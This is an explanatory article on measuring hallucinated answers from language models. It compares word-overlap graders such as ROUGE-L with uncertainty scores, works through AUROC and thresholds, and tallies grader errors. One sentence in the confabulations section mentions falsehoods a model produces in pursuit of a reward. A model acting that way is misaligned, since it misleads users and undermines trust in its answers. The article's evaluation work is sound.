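# Word overlap and model uncertainty as ways to detect hallucinated answers from language models

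## What overlap and uncertainty each measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are false, which researchers call hallucination. Checking every answer by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers look for scores that a computer can calculate and that tend to differ between true and false answers. One common kind, the overlap score, counts how many words an answer shares with another text, usually one already known to be correct. Another, the uncertainty score, measures how unsure the model was when it answered, and needs no correct answer for comparison.

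Take a question that appears among the examples of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*: of which European country is fado the national music? The dataset lists one correct answer, the reference answer, which is "Portugal". Now imagine three replies:

- "Portugal."
- "Fado belongs to the Portuguese, who regard it as their national music."
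- "Fado is the national music of Spain."

An overlap score gives the first reply full marks. The other two both get zero because neither contains the word "Portugal", even though one is a correct answer in different words and the other is false. An uncertainty score uses other evidence, such as the probability the model gave to its own words or how often it gives the same answer when asked again. A single "Spain" among nineteen answers of "Portugal" looks suspicious, but a model that says "Spain" all twenty times scores as well as if it had given the correct answer every time.

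Word overlap measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and uncertainty measures how strongly the model favors one answer. Neither measures truth, so each is useful only to the extent that it correlates with correctness.

### Hallucinated answers and confabulations

A hallucinated answer states something false as if it were true, or something unsupported where the task demands support. The definition has two parts because the word's meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even a part that is true. It later came to cover factual errors about the world in general. The paper illustrates the resulting confusion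 with a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on trivia questions would call it correct.

The same distinction applies to tests that use short reference answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates reference faithfulness, which requires the reference to support everything in the answer, from factual correctness, which requires that nothing in the answer be false, whether or not the reference mentions it. If the reference is just "Portugal", the answer "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" is factually correct but fails on reference faithfulness, because the reference doesn't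 mention the capital. Faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries or for answers drawn from retrieved documents, but usually not for trivia. Valjakka and colleagues object that automated marking may apply it to trivia anyway.

The words "as if it were true" also matter, because they exclude abstentions such as "I don't know" from hallucinated answers. But "I don't know" shares no words with "Portugal", and neither does "Spain", so a marking rule based only on shared words will mark both wrong.

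Only some hallucinated answers change from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues call claims confabulations when they are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

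A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data will give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such errors from confabulations, along with systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, because they think the causes differ even where the symptom looks the same. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) includes the cause in its definition of a confabulation, which is an answer that has no support in the training data or the prompt and arises from the model's uncertainty. Whether an answer meets this definition is harder to check from outside the model than whether it changes on a second try.

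The boundary between confabulations and repeated errors is not sharp. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. The answers varied, as in a confabulation, but none was the correct answer, 1. The distinction still matters because many uncertainty scores measure variation between runs. This makes them well suited to detecting confabulations but of little use for detecting errors that a model repeats.

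### Tokens, probabilities and sampled answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where a model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold".

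The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_L,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁).

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

A model's answer depends on the decoding rule used to choose each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the Bank of Canada sentence always continues with "raise", and the same question should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so "cut" turns up in about three runs out of ten. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling favour the most likely tokens even more, and temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding. Sampled answers are several answers drawn from one model for one question. The greedy answer usually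 represents what a user would see, and the sampled answers show what else the model might have written.

These probabilities belong to strings of words rather than meanings, so rewording can distort an uncertainty score much as it distorted the overlap score of the fado reply. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) imagine a model that, asked for the capital of France, gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two answers that mean Paris add up to 0.9. Semantic entropy, their proposed score, adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

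### What needs the answer key

Word overlap can score an answer only when there is a reference answer to compare it with. A company running a chatbot has no list of correct answers to the questions its users will ask tomorrow, so it can't use overlap to check the chatbot's replies. Researchers do have reference answers for test questions, so they can use overlap as a grader (often called a "correctness function" in papers), which marks each answer right or wrong against the reference. Other graders look for an exact match or use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to grade the answer. The judge needs the reference answer too. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, a 2026 paper, the judge decides only whether an answer matches the reference and does not assess independently whether the answer is true.

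A detector estimates how likely an answer is to be hallucinated, and it does so without seeing the reference answer. Uncertainty scores can be used this way. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the usual method, which is to choose a threshold and flag every answer whose uncertainty exceeds it. Pesaranghader and Li list uncertainty estimation among the methods that can screen answers in real time. Reference answers may still be needed beforehand, because choosing a sensible threshold requires some answers of known quality. So does training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Once that work is done, the detector can run on questions nobody has answered before.

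It is less clear what an uncertainty score measures. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of uncertainty for generated text. Some scores apply to a particular answer, others to the question. A question-level score computed from twenty sampled answers about fado is the same for all three replies above, so it can indicate that the question is risky but can't identify the false reply. High uncertainty also doesn't always mean hallucination. When Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores on four benchmarks and three models, the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

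Overlap is also used in two settings without an answer key. One is comparing an answer with a source document, such as a summary with the article it condenses. This check can run on live output because the document is available when the model writes, but it is a poor check. Liu and colleagues invent an earnings report in which a company misses analysts' expectations, and a summary which says the company exceeds them. Changing that one verb reverses the meaning but barely reduces the overlap. Valjakka and colleagues cite earlier studies that found overlap scores to be of limited use as measures of faithfulness when compared with human annotators' judgments.

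Overlap can also be measured between sampled answers. One method that Kuhn and colleagues compare with their own samples several answers to one question and averages the overlap between every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten answers. It measures overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Low average overlap suggests that the model keeps changing its answer, so overlap serves here as an uncertainty score and the method is a detector. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 have nothing in common, so the method would rightly give high uncertainty. It would also give high uncertainty for a model that alternates between "Portugal" and "the Portuguese one", although the two answers mean the same thing.

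### AUROC and the usual test

To find out whether a detector works, researchers ask whether it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The standard summary is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves. The area under it has a simpler reading, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write as a probability:

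AUROC = P(uncertainty of a right answer < uncertainty of a wrong answer),

where someone picks the right answer and the wrong answer at random. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose there are four answers:

| Answer | Right or wrong | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.1 |
| B | right | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | wrong | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives four pairs. D scores higher than both A and B, so two pairs are in the correct order. C scores higher than A but lower than B, which adds one more. Three of the four pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. This makes it easy to compare detectors whose scores run on different scales, but AUROC does not determine where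 to put the threshold.

The usual test then goes like this:

1. Put each question in a dataset to the model and keep one main answer.
2. Grade that answer against the reference.
3. Run the detector, which does not see the reference, to get an uncertainty score.
4. Compute the AUROC of the scores against the grades.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, is a typical case. It counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.5, and as a hallucination if the score is lower.

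Papers differ in how they carry out the first two steps. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, grade the greedy answer and draw ten further answers at temperature 1 for the uncertainty scores. Farquhar and colleagues do nearly the same, but draw the main answer at temperature 0.1. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes an alternative in which the grader marks each of twenty sampled answers and the majority verdict becomes the label for the question. The two approaches can label the same question differently, for instance when the greedy answer is right but most of the samples are wrong.

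Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. About 60 per cent used AUROC. For grading, 26 papers used LLM judges and 19 used overlap scores, with some using more than one grader. Only six used human labels. Of the 61 papers that automated the grading, 14 checked the grader against human judgement.

The test therefore measures how well a detector predicts the grader's verdict. Errors the model repeats count against a detector built to find confabulations, which is why Farquhar and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. The grader's mistakes also change the detector's result. In the example with four answers, A is right and has the lowest uncertainty, but if it were worded like the second fado reply, an overlap grader would mark it wrong. B would then be the only answer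 marked right, and only D, of the three marked wrong, would have higher uncertainty than B. The AUROC would drop from 0.75 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. If the grader had marked only B wrong instead, all three answers marked wrong would have higher uncertainty than A, and the same uncertainty scores would give a perfect AUROC of 1.

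## Scoring an answer by its word overlap with a reference

The overlap score that detector papers use most often as a grader is ROUGE-L. A program grades an answer with it in five steps:

1. Put both texts in lower case, remove the punctuation and split them into words.
2. Find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words stand between them.
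3. Divide its length by the number of words in the answer to get precision, and by the number of words in the reference to get recall. Then combine the two into one number, F1.
4. If the dataset accepts several answers, do this for each of them and keep the best score.
5. Mark the answer right if its score passes a chosen threshold.

### Computing ROUGE-L

A word-overlap score depends on which words count as matches. Lin and Och (2004), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, compare the reference "police killed the gunman" with the machine translation "police kill the gunman". A plain comparison treats "killed" and "kill" as different words. Lin and Och also tried stemming, which cuts words back to a common root, so the two would match.

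For the second step, a program fills in a table. In another of the paper's examples, the candidate is "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom. The table has a row for each word of the reference and a column for each word of the candidate. Each cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence of the two texts up to that row and column.

| | (start) | the | gunman | kill | police |
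|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| killed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gunman | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives the rule for filling in the table. Where the row's word and the column's word match, the program enters one more than the number diagonally up and to the left. Where they differ, it copies the larger of the numbers above and to the left. The bottom right cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence, which is 2, for "the gunman". "Police" is also in both texts, but it comes before "the gunman" in one and after it in the other, so no common subsequence contains all three words.

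If the subsequence has L words, the reference m words and the answer n words, then

precision = L / n,  recall = L / m,  F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n).

Here all three equal 0.5. For "police kill the gunman", where L is 3, they equal 0.75. Lin and Och's general formula includes a weight that can favour recall or precision, and F1 weights the two equally.

An example from *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* shows what the last two steps do. A question in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, asks which genes affect a patient's response to the drug warfarin, and the dataset lists twelve accepted answers. The model replied "VKORC1 and CYP2C9". Both genes are on the list, and one of the reply's three words matches each of them, for an F1 of exactly 0.5. The reply counted as right because the paper's threshold is "at least 0.5",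 but would have failed a threshold of "more than 0.5". Keeping the best score treats the twelve entries as alternatives, so the model did not need to name the other ten.

### Why longer answers score lower

Recall divides by the length of the reference, which stays the same whatever the model writes. Extra words in the answer can't shorten the common subsequence, so they never lower recall. They do lower precision, and F1 falls with it. When the reference is a single word and the answer contains it once, F1 is 2 / (n + 1), as in these replies to the question about fado:

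| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is Portugal | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Fado is the national music of Portugal | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Spain, France or Portugal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With a one-word reference, a threshold of "more than 0.3" therefore accepts answers of up to five words, "at least 0.5" accepts up to three, and "more than 0.5" accepts up to two.

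Recall avoids this problem, but Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can score well on it by listing several wrong answers next to the right one, as in the last row. When they use recall as a grader, they set the threshold at 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in order. That threshold is strict, so "Gagarin" would fail against "Yuri Gagarin", although its F1 is 0.67.

### Exact match, ROUGE-1, SQuAD F1 and BLEU

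Other overlap scores differ mainly in how they treat word order. Exact match gives 1 if the two texts are identical after clean-up and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order and, in the form used here, combines precision and recall into F1. SQuAD F1, from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is calculated in nearly the same way and ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" (*SQuAD*, 2016).

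BLEU, a score for translations, uses precision only. It takes the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, then the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to a chosen length, and computes the geometric mean of these shares. A very short candidate can easily get high precision, so when the candidate is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − m/n), where m is the reference's length and n is the candidate's. BLEU-2 stops at two-word sequences. For "police kill the gunman", three of four words and one of three pairs match, so BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5.

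The table scores three of Lin and Och's candidates against "police killed the gunman", without stemming:

| Candidate | Exact match | ROUGE-1 | SQuAD F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Only ROUGE-L distinguishes the first candidate from the second, which reverses the meaning. It does worse on the third, where "the gunman" and "police killed" both match the reference but appear in swapped order. ROUGE-L can count only one of these matching phrases, so it gives the third candidate the same score as the second.

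These differences mostly disappear on question-answering data because the references are short. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most references in the datasets they examined had only one or two words, which leaves little or no word order to compare. In tests by Kuhn and colleagues on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 with a threshold of 0.3 gave the same accuracy, 82.4 per cent. BLEU is an exception because, as Lin and Och point out, it gives zero to any text with no match at the longest sequence length. BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words, so it scores every one-word answer zero unless someone modifies the formula.

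### From summaries to short answers

Chin-Yew Lin released ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a software package for evaluating summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. Lin and Och tested ROUGE-L on eight systems' translations of 919 Chinese passages and found that it correlated well with human ratings of accuracy and fluency. But they first averaged the ratings and scores for each system, so their result supports using ROUGE-L to rank systems. Testing a hallucination detector requires deciding whether each individual answer is right, which is harder than ranking systems.

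Judging whether an answer was correct used to be fairly easy in question answering. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage that goes with the question. Systems only had to choose the right stretch. *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021) points out that this makes their answers easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

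People didn't always answer in the same words. When *SQuAD* treated one person's answer as a prediction and other people's answers as references, exact match was 77.0 per cent and F1 was 86.8 per cent. Most mismatches came from optional words, so giving partial credit was sensible. For example, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" get an exact match of 0 but a SQuAD F1 of 0.67.

Santilli and colleagues argue that overlap scores worked in this setting because developers had trained the systems on the dataset's answers, so they learned its style as well as its content. A chatbot without this training may reply in a full sentence or add an explanation. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by including example answers in the prompt. For TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues showed the model ten questions with brief answers, such as "The Full Monty", before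 asking the real one. Santilli and colleagues think such examples help but do not remove the underlying weakness.

### Thresholds in detector papers

There is no standard threshold, and secondary sources disagree about which thresholds well-known papers used. Santilli and colleagues list 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues and 0.3 for Farquhar and colleagues. But in the original papers, Kuhn and colleagues required a ROUGE-L above 0.3, and Farquhar and colleagues required a SQuAD F1 above 0.5.

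Farquhar and colleagues applied that rule only in an additional experiment, where answers were a few words long. In their main experiments, the models wrote whole sentences, whose overlap with a short reference was "invariably too small", so the researchers used GPT-4 to grade the answers. For example, a ten-word sentence that contains a one-word reference gets an F1 score of 2/11, or 0.18.

Valjakka and colleagues give the scoring rules used in four other detector papers from 2024, by Duan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Qiu and Miikkulainen. Santilli and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Aichberger and colleagues that tried a range of thresholds.

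| Paper | Overlap score | Threshold for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 (short answers only) | SQuAD F1 | above 0.5 |
| Duan and colleagues, 2024 | ROUGE-L | above 0.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | ROUGE-L | above 0.5 |
| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | ROUGE-L | at least 0.5, with 0.3 as a check |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024 | ROUGE-L | above 0.3, or 0.1 to 1.0 |
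| Aichberger and colleagues, 2025 | ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| *Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, 2025 | ROUGE-L | at least 0.5 |

The entry for Qiu and Miikkulainen has two values because Valjakka and colleagues report the first and Santilli and colleagues report the second. Both reports may be right if Qiu and Miikkulainen used 0.3 for their main results and the range as a check.

The choice can change a model's apparent accuracy considerably. Kuhn and colleagues graded the same model's answers under several rules:

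| Rule | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 82.4% |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| Exact match | 39.4% | 64.6% |

They also checked the 0.3 rule by grading 200 answers by hand. The rule matched the human grades 96 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 89 per cent on CoQA. This is good evidence for using a lenient threshold on brief answers from the model they tested, but not on answers from wordier models. Santilli and colleagues found that the threshold that best matched human graders varied between datasets and depended heavily on answer length.

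Researchers still use overlap. *Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, from October 2025, defends its ROUGE-L threshold by comparing it to marking a short-answer exam by keywords. It argues that this works when the accepted answers are short and the dataset lists many of them, and it recommends other graders for long answers and conversations. The comparison fits recall better than F1, since an examiner looking for keywords wouldn't deduct marks for the words around them. The paper gives worked examples but doesn't report how often its scores agree with human graders. Most of the examples are only a few words long, where F1 and keyword marking usually agree. For example, "Yuri Gagarin" passes against "Gagarin" with a score of 0.67, and "3%" passes against "about 3%".

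### Overlap with a source document

When the comparison text is a source document, as in summarisation or in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, F1 is not useful because the source is much longer than the answer. If a 50-word summary copies all its words in order from a 1,000-word article, its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.05 and its F1 is below 0.1. Precision is the useful measure here because it gives the share of the summary's words that match words in the article.

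Low precision shows that the model used its own wording, but not whether it invented something or paraphrased the article correctly. High precision shows that the model stayed close to the article's wording, which makes large invented passages unlikely. Small errors, like the reversed verb in the earnings summary, can still go undetected, because one wrong word in the 50-word summary lowers precision only from 1 to 0.98.

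Valjakka and colleagues describe a standard distinction between content that contradicts the source and content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Overlap has a better chance of catching the second kind, because an added claim often uses words that aren't in the source. A contradiction can consist entirely of words from the source, as "the gunman killed police" does when the article says that police killed the gunman. Checking word order helps somewhat when the source is one sentence, but less when it is a long article, because "killed" and "police" may well appear again later and complete the match.

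When the reference is a retrieved passage, high overlap suggests that the answer's wording came from that passage. It doesn't show that the passage was accurate or relevant to the question, so an answer that copies an outdated figure from a web page can still score highly.

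## Correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right

An overlap grader can reject a correct answer or accept a false one. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give examples of both from short factual questions:

| Question | Model's answer | Reference answer | ROUGE-L | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 1813 | 0.15 | right |
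| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Elevation | Relief | 0 | right |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | wrong |

The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* scores 2/13 because only one of its twelve words matches the one-word reference. "Elevation" scores zero because it shares no word with "relief". The question asks for any one element of a map, so "rivers" would also be correct and score zero. In "23 episodes", one of the two words matches the reference, but the number is wrong.

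A threshold of 0.3 therefore rejects the two correct answers and accepts the false one. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because "There are 24 episodes in season 14" is true but scores 4/9, or 0.44, which is lower than the score for the false answer "23 episodes". Any threshold that accepts the true answer also accepts the false one.

### How long a correct answer can be

A correct answer can be longer when the reference is longer. If the reference has m words and an answer of n words contains all of them in order, the longest common subsequence has m words too, so

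F1 = 2m / (m + n).

This score is above a threshold t only if n < m(2/t − 1). For a threshold of 0.3, the answer must be less than 5.67 times as long as the reference. If the score must be at least 0.5, the answer can be up to three times as long.

| Words in the reference | Longest correct answer that passes "above 0.3" | Longest that passes "at least 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 3 words |
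| 2 | 11 words | 6 words |
| 3 | 16 words | 9 words |
| 5 | 28 words | 15 words |

When a model answers correctly in a full sentence, the answer usually scores high enough on word overlap to be marked right if the reference is a three-word name, but not if it is a year, because one matching word is too small a share of the sentence. The same model can therefore look better on questions about people than on questions about dates.

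Longer references also make false details harder to catch. An answer that copies an m-word reference with one word wrong scores (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two words, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test set that includes a question about when a Carrie Underwood album went gold. The reference is "October 23, 2018", so an answer that is one day off scores 0.67 and passes every threshold in common use.

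*Tomayto, Tomahto: Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) reports a worse case. The question was how NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems, are related. The reference answer was "NP is not equal to co-NP". The system answered "P is not equal to NP", which is about a different pair of classes, but still got a SQuAD F1 of 0.84.

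### Which error is more common

Bulian and colleagues asked people to compare systems' answers with SQuAD references when the two differed. The raters judged 55 per cent of these pairs equivalent, meaning that the system's answer was at least as good as the reference. SQuAD F1 with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with the raters on 76 per cent of the test pairs, and a threshold tuned on other data raised this to 83 per cent. Some of the remaining errors occur because overlap scores don't take the question into account, so they treat redundant and necessary words alike. For example, "secondary school" is a complete answer to a question about which teachers are retiring, even though the reference reads "secondary school teachers".

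For the systems that Bulian and colleagues tested, this did little harm to the totals. These systems copied their answers from a passage, and the best of them had an average F1 of 95.0, compared with 96.8 per cent correct according to the raters. Chatbots and similar models suffer much more. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded twelve systems by hand on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google searches. Four of the systems show the pattern:

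| System | Exact match | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR, trained for the task | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR², trained for the task | 53.2% | 73.1% |

EMDR² ranked first of the twelve models by exact match, while the human graders preferred InstructGPT with examples. Exact match is stricter than ROUGE-L, but InstructGPT without examples also had the lowest average F1, which gives partial credit.

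Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Half gave the reference answer in different words. Another 21 per cent answered questions with many possible answers, and 15 per cent were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". In some cases the reference was wrong. For example, the dataset lists "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so a system that correctly answered "Mestizos" was marked wrong.

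*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) measures how often word overlap rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. It uses 1,200 answers from four models, of which human graders judged 961 right and 239 wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap score F1 accepted only 39 per cent of the right answers and 3.8 per cent of the wrong ones, so roughly 590 right answers failed and nine wrong ones passed. Of the right answers, 448 scored 0.3 or less, 61 per cent of them because they contained extra words.

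On answers like these, a pass from an overlap grader is fairly good evidence that the answer is right, while a fail says little.

### The human check on ROUGE-L

Janiak and colleagues tested ROUGE-L as a way to label hallucinations. They took 200 answers to NQ-Open questions from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had three annotators mark each one as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal states nothing false. They compared the human labels with those from ROUGE-L (at a threshold of 0.3) and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini.

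Precision and recall here describe the grader's verdicts on answers, not the overlap between words. Precision is the share of flagged answers that the annotators also found wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the grader flagged.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The paper reports these rates without the counts. All the figures fit if the annotators found 70 of the 200 answers wrong and each grader caught 67 of those. In that case, the judge also flagged 24 correct answers as wrong, and ROUGE-L flagged 100.

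The counts also explain the last column, which is easy to misread as a percentage of matching verdicts. It fits Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

ROUGE-L agreed with the annotators on 97 of 200 answers (48.5%). A grader that flagged the same number of answers at random would agree with them on about 40%, so ROUGE-L's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.142. The judge agreed with the annotators on 173 answers (86.5%), and its kappa is 0.723.

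ROUGE-L missed very few hallucinations, but most of the answers it flagged were correct. *The Illusion of Progress* describes this result inconsistently. According to the preprint's abstract, ROUGE has high recall and low precision, but according to its findings, ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations. The version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, corrects the findings but still mentions "high precision" in the next paragraph. The table, which is the same in both versions, supports high recall and low precision.

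Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the figures don't describe ordinary answers. The two can't have disagreed on all 200 cases, as an appendix implies, because if each flagged 67 of the same 70 wrong answers, they must have agreed on at least 64 of them. The reconstructed counts allow between 76 and 130 disagreements. That many disagreements still make at least one of the graders look much worse than it would on a random sample.

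The paper's comparison on all answers from three datasets is fairer, although it uses the judge's verdicts in place of human ones. ROUGE had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.97 on Mistral's answers, and a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.93 on those of Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. If the judge was right, 37% of the Mistral answers that ROUGE flagged and 27% of the Llama answers it flagged were still false alarms.

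### How far accuracy figures move

Janiak and colleagues also report how many answers each grader accepted, both when the prompt held only an instruction and the question and when it included five examples of brief answers:

| Dataset | Model | ROUGE-L, no examples | Judge, no examples | ROUGE-L, five examples | Judge, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
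| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8% | 25.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |

When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L marked 7.8 per cent of its answers correct and the judge marked 39.0 per cent correct. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. To score perfectly on the ROUGE-L labels, a detector would have to flag 92 per cent of the answers, including many correct ones. Many detectors did worse when Janiak and colleagues re-scored them with the judge's labels.

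### Longer texts and other languages

Overlap with a source passage has a similar problem, but the size of the problem depends on the task. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, annotators also judged whether a passage fully supported each of 544 answers. The share of an answer's words found in the passage correlated with their verdicts at 0.50, close to GPT-4's 0.55. F1 against the passage correlated at −0.10, because the passage is much longer than any answer.

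The results were weaker for biographies that a model wrote from memory. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, had BLOOMZ-mt write biographies of 500 people in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. They checked some of the English and Chinese sentences by hand. ROUGE-L precision had a correlation of only 0.17 with the share of facts in a sentence that Wikipedia supported. The correlation was 0.49 for a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. For overlap between several biographies of the same person, which needs no reference, it was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero in their sample.

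The score barely worked in some languages. ROUGE-L precision was 86 per cent in Swedish but 5 per cent in Russian, 2 per cent in Ukrainian, 1 per cent in Thai and zero in Persian. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model wrote very short texts in Swedish too. A more likely cause is software that can't split or match words in some scripts. If so, the low scores don't show whether the biographies were true. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer had no human labels in these languages to check this.

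### Asking for brief answers

Janiak and colleagues had already asked for short answers, which should reduce the errors if extra words cause most of them. Even the prompt without examples told the model to answer "as briefly as possible", but Mistral still scored 7.8 per cent on NQ-Open. Changing the instruction to "in few words" barely changed the length of its answers.

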